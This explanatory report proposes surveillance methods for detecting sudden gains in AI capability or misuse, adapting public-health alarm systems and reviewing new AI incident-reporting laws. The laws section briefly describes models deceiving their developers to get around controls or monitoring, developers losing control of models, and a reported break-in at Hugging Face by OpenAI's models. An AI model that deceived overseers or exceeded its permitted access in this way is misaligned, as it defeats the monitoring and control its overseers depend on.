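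| Job postings | Fewer openings for beginners | 2–4 months |
| Payroll records, counting hires | Lower hiring in exposed occupations | 3–6 months |
| Payroll records, counting jobs | Gradual loss of junior jobs | About a year |
| Official employer survey | Decline of a whole sector | 6–12 months, subject to revision |
| Household survey | Very large change in one occupation | More than a year |
| Stock prices | Damage to a listed company's business | 1–4 months |
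| Bond yields | Change in investors' beliefs over many releases | Several years |
| Complaints to the FBI and FTC | Wave of fraud or more persuasive scams | Weeks for the agencies, months for the public |
| Banks' suspicious-activity reports | New fraud method or automated fraud | 2–3 months for the Treasury |
| Victim surveys | Large lasting rise in fraud | More than a year |

A well-run series of public benchmarks should detect a change in the pace of AI progress within about six months. Fraud complaints and hiring records could be faster, but only for an agency with access to the raw data. Hiring also has a delay that the table leaves out, since a company may take a year to decide that a new model lets it hire fewer beginners.

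## Dashboards and the investigation of alarms

An agency that receives fraud complaints or hiring records every day still has to investigate its alarms. Public health staff do much of this work on a dashboard, a program that shows the data streams, lists the alarms and lets them open the records behind each alarm.

The CDC's national program uses a dashboard called ESSENCE, which Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*. ESSENCE had about 3,800 users in 2021, and nearly 6,000 health care facilities sent data to the national version every day. It sorts patients' complaints into syndromes by keyword, runs several detectors on the counts and lists the alerts. Users can then see the counts on a chart or map, split them by age or hospital, read individual records, and search for terms that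 no standard syndrome covers.

In 2018 the health department of Maricopa County, Arizona, used such a search to look for signs of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which is not normally present there. When a child's record matched, the department called the hospital, which reversed a medication decision that might have killed the child.

The detectors in ESSENCE respond only to high counts, because most low counts come from closed clinics or computer problems. An AI version would also need to detect decreases, since a drop in hiring could be a sign of a jump in capability.

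Burkom and colleagues write that successful users of detectors never base a public health response on an alert alone. These users value the detectors more for tracking known events and checking rumors.

### From alarm to decision

*Syndromic Surveillance on the Epidemiologist's Desktop*, by Hurt-Mullen and Coberly, sets out a procedure for investigating alerts, drawing on daily use of ESSENCE in Montgomery County, Maryland, and a discussion with ten users and experts. Most of the procedure also applies to AI, with tests of a model replacing laboratory work. Suppose an agency normally receives 1,000 reports a week of callers impersonating a relative, with a standard deviation of 40, and one week it receives 1,400.

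**Data check.** Investigators first check whether the data are complete and comparable with earlier weeks. CDC's *Quick Start Guide to Using ESSENCE* also covers data completeness before the alert list. In this example, 150 of the reports come from a bank that has just joined the system, and 50 are duplicates. Without them, the count is 1,200.

**Ordinary explanations.** Health departments compare an alert with the usual season for flu or pollen. The fraud agency can look at reports of stolen paper checks, which AI should hardly affect. Those reports are up 5% after a television program about scams, so the agency raises its expected count for impersonation calls to 1,050. The excess is now 150 reports, or 14%, down from 40% at the start but still nearly four standard deviations.

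Hurt-Mullen and Coberly recommend giving this work to people who know the community and its current events. For AI, these people would need to know about recent model releases, price changes and new reporting forms.

Before checking whether another source shows the event, an investigator should ask whether that source ought to show it yet. If criminals are making more of these calls, banks should be freezing more suspicious transfers within a week or two. A yearly victim survey could not show the rise yet, so the lack of a rise there would not be evidence against one. Hurt-Mullen and Coberly suggest choosing one main data stream and using the others to confirm or refine what it shows.

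If the banks also report a rise, the agency can test the models that criminals might be using by giving a new model and an older one the same tasks, tools and budget. If the older model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 50%, the agency needs about 90 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

A clear gain shows that the new model could have caused the rise, but not that criminals used it. To find out whether they did, the agency needs the AI company's misuse records. A negative result doesn't rule out AI as the cause, because the criminals may have a stolen model or better tools for an old one.

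In response to an alarm, the agency can close the case, keep watching, ask companies for records, warn banks or seek limits on a model. The more harm a step would do if the alarm were false, the more evidence the agency needs before taking it.

The later steps can be hard, as New York's health department found. When an alarm covered a single neighborhood, staff read the patient list, checked other data such as pharmacy sales and called the hospital. If they were still worried, they asked for that day's patient log up to noon. Eight hospitals could send it electronically, while the others photocopied a paper logbook, blacked out the names and faxed the copy. None of the 138 local alarms led staff to an outbreak.

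A doctor and an analyst decided whether to investigate each alarm. According to Balter and colleagues, the department has written documentation for only 20 of the 236 stomach-illness alarms. An agency that keeps so few records can't later work out which kinds of alarm were worth pursuing. An AI agency should record the outcome of every alarm, including those it quickly dismisses.

### Thirty-five thousand alerts a week

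*What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (Coletta and Zhou, 2019) reports that the national ESSENCE system produces about 35,000 statistical alerts a week and that a local one can produce 5,000. Health workers often ignore these alerts altogether.

ESSENCE has a summary list that limits the expected share of false alerts. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group collects health data from across the United States, and its system handles up to 5 million data points a day. Researchers in the group argue that sending an alert whenever a value passes a threshold fails at this scale. If all the data points followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations would produce about 6,750 alerts a day by chance. Reducing that to ten would require a threshold that only one in 500,000 data points would exceed by chance.

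A few hundred past values are too few to estimate such a threshold. Joshi recounts in *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring* that Delphi tried stricter thresholds, but found them arbitrary and missed some important events. Tuning hundreds of signals by hand was tedious, and the group eventually switched its alerts off.

In *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues add two objections that would apply even with fewer alerts. First, an alert looks the same whether a value is just over the limit or far beyond it, so reviewers don't know where to start or when they can safely stop. Second, when staff tune a detector to match their expectations, it tends to find the kinds of event they already know about. On a day with no interesting alerts, they can't tell whether nothing unusual happened or the thresholds are wrong.

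Their alternative scores every new data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect. The scores are comparable between streams, so the program can rank all the points in one list. Reviewers start at the top and stop when they run out of time or the items are no longer interesting.

### The 54-fold gain

Delphi evaluated its ranking system over three months of real use. Three reviewers worked with it while the team added features one at a time, in phases of three to four weeks. The additions were filters, displays of the places and sources with the most anomalies, and a history of how each score had changed as the data were revised. The team registered its plan before the evaluation.

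Reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as before. They went from finding one or two events in a session to recording up to 49.

The 54-fold figure compares a ranked list with manual browsing, although both papers on the system present it as a gain over alert-based methods. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, explain that the reviewers in the comparison had abandoned alerts and gone back to browsing charts by hand, often guided by the news.

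Some of the gain also did not come from ranking. The new system was five times as fast as a bare prototype that already ranked the data, so a factor of about five came from the better interface or from practice. The remaining factor of about 11 includes every change between manual browsing and the prototype. One reviewer said the old methods had involved a lot of scrolling, sorting and documenting.

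The measure also gives a faulty data feed the same weight as an outbreak, since both count as events. Reviewers corrected none of their records, compared with at least three corrections with the prototype, so accuracy does not seem to have fallen. In about 14% of events, the program flagged a point near the event instead of the event itself, and a person had to notice the difference.

The evaluation did not measure how many important events the reviewers missed. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that events the reviewers never saw were far more common than events they misjudged. A stronger test would give one group of reviewers a ranked list and another the same number of threshold alerts from the same days, then count the later-confirmed outbreaks each group found.

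### Why keep fixed thresholds?

Once scores are comparable between streams, a threshold is a cutoff score in the ranked list. If reviewers investigate every item above the threshold, the required evidence stays the same but their workload varies. They can keep the workload fixed by investigating a set number of items from the top of the list, whatever the strength of the evidence. However, they will then investigate the top items even on a day when nothing has happened, and a busy reviewer may stop before reaching an important one.

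If an agency announces a fixed threshold, such as three times the usual number of reports, companies and officials also know what will start an investigation. They can't easily dismiss the alarm, because they agreed to the threshold before they knew whom it would embarrass. With a ranked list, nobody has to act on any item, and a manager can always say that the reviewers had more urgent work.

For this reason, stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report on a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, recommends similar "circuit breakers" for AI systems. Abraham and colleagues want experts instead of counts to decide which of their six phases a risk has reached, but they also suggest escalation rules with thresholds for risks that are probably expanding.

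Delphi's main objection is also weaker for AI, which has few useful data streams. Checking 20 streams weekly with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms a year. The problem returns if the agency splits each stream into 100 industries, methods or languages, which would produce about 1,040 false alarms a year.

An agency could therefore use both a ranked list of the detailed series, to guide reviewers' daily attention, and fixed thresholds on a few main streams. Crossing a threshold would require a written investigation. The agency would still have to review the thresholds on a set schedule, because last year's limit can be far too low for a stream that has since tripled.

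### Who has the missing data?

AI companies have the information that would help most in investigating an alarm. They know how many people use each model, roughly what for, which requests their safeguards refuse and which accounts they have banned for misuse. Usage figures would let investigators convert public incident counts into rates, and misuse records could let them connect a rise in fraud to a particular model.

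Other useful records are scattered across many organizations. McGregor lists about 7 that track AI and algorithmic incidents, 16 that deal in threat intelligence and 19 industry centers for sharing security information, among many others. Information is also split between a model's developer, which knows things about the model that other companies can't find out, and the companies that build products on it, which see effects the developer never does. The Future Society notes that their contracts usually prevent them from seeing each other's data.

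Companies have good reason to keep quiet about failures, because the records that help engineers fix a product also help anyone who sues over it. McGregor thinks this makes accident data politically harder to collect than security data, which companies already exchange. According to The Future Society, most AI incidents come to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

### Reporting laws

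Governments receive some of this information under new laws:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages |
| What developers report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office or national authorities |
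| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish individual reports |

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

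- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

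"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These definitions leave out most of what a surveillance system would need to count. They exclude a large wave of small frauds and a sudden gain in capability that has not yet hurt anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 caused no known deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth item describes.

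Another part of the law may be more useful for detecting jumps. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Such a summary could describe a new capability before the public knows that the model exists.

The public won't see these summaries or the incident reports, because both are exempt from California's public records law. Members of the public can submit their own incident reports through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The yearly summary will combine incidents and remove names, and an incident in February might not appear in it until 11 months later.

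New York's law is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law defines catastrophic risk as California's does (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the law before the March amendment. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal review can delay the report.

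The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, to include serious harm to property, the environment or fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will report to national authorities once that part of the act applies.

### Sharing data without exposing users or secrets

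Conversations with an AI system can reveal illnesses, family problems or business plans, so companies can't simply hand them to an agency. They can share counts, but even a count may identify someone if it covers two people in a small town. Hiding every count below five would protect those people but also hide the first cases of a new kind of misuse. One compromise is to publish only the larger counts and let a few vetted investigators see the small ones.

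Privacy rules often stop health departments that use ESSENCE from exchanging patient records, so the departments share search definitions instead. Each runs the same search on its own data and tells the others what it found. AI companies could do the same with an agreed definition of, say, attempted voice fraud, although an auditor would have to check that they all applied it the same way.

Usage figures are commercially sensitive, but a detector needs only relative changes. A company could set its January usage to 100 and report 130 in June without revealing how many customers it has. If fraud complaints also rose by 30%, growth in use would be enough to explain the increase. The index would still reveal the growth rate, which competitors and investors would like to know, so companies might prefer to give it to an intermediary. The Future Society recommends bodies like the cybersecurity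 industry's sharing centers, which would collect sensitive reports and pass on anonymous or combined versions.

### Testing the system before anyone relies on it

Replaying past data one day at a time is fair only if the designers choose the data streams, baseline, settings and thresholds beforehand and use archived copies of any database that editors have since corrected. The choice of baseline alone can shift the date of an alarm by a month, as it did with software flaws in 2026.

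A good replay also tests the investigators. Without knowing the outcome, they would receive each alarm with the documents available on that date and write down what they would have done. This is difficult with famous events because people remember how they ended.

Replaying past data can't prove much because there have been too few jumps. If a system caught all three candidate jumps since 2024, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Likewise, a system with no false alarms in five years of quiet data could still average 0.6 a year.

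Inserting simulated jumps into real data gives many more trials while keeping the real seasonal patterns, noise and reporting errors. To simulate a 20% jump in a stream of about 1,000 reports a week, the tester picks a random date and adds about 200 reports to every week after it, with some random variation. If only 40% of reports normally arrive in the first week, only about 80 of the extra ones should be visible by then, or the system will seem to detect jumps faster than it does.

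The tester repeats this with hundreds of dates, jumps of different sizes, and slow rises as well as sudden steps. The results show how often the system detects each kind of jump and how long detection takes. Running the same system on the unaltered data gives the rate of false alarms.

A system can detect every simulated jump and still miss a real one that spreads through the data in a way the testers didn't think of. The trials also reuse the same few years of background data, so a thousand trials provide much less evidence than a thousand separate years would. After both tests, it would be sensible to run the system for several months without acting on its alarms, to see how it handles late files and changed forms.

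### Offenders who adapt

A virus may happen to mutate so that a test no longer detects it, but people who misuse AI can learn what an agency or company is watching and deliberately change what they do. They may move to another service, switch to a different kind of fraud or spread out their activity so that no single count looks unusual.

A falling count of misuse is hard to interpret because banned users may move to services that keep no records. Suppose 1,000 people use one company's model for fraud, and the company bans 400 of them. If 300 of those move to such a service, the company's count falls by 40%, but the total number of people using models for fraud falls by only 10%. Disease counts rarely have this problem because patients don't usually avoid a hospital for taking part in disease surveillance.

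Past data is also a poor guide because offenders adapt. A detector that learns from the offenders a company has caught will be best at finding people who behave like them. More careful offenders are missing from the training data, and their share may grow as less careful ones are caught or learn from them. Replaying old data can't test for this, because the offenders in it were not reacting to the new system.

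Publishing thresholds therefore has a drawback when the agency is monitoring for misuse. The agency could keep the exact limits secret but give them to an auditor beforehand, so that officials still can't change them after an alarm. It can also rely more on harms that are difficult to hide from the victim, such as money missing from an account, and have staff review a random sample of cases that set off no alarm.
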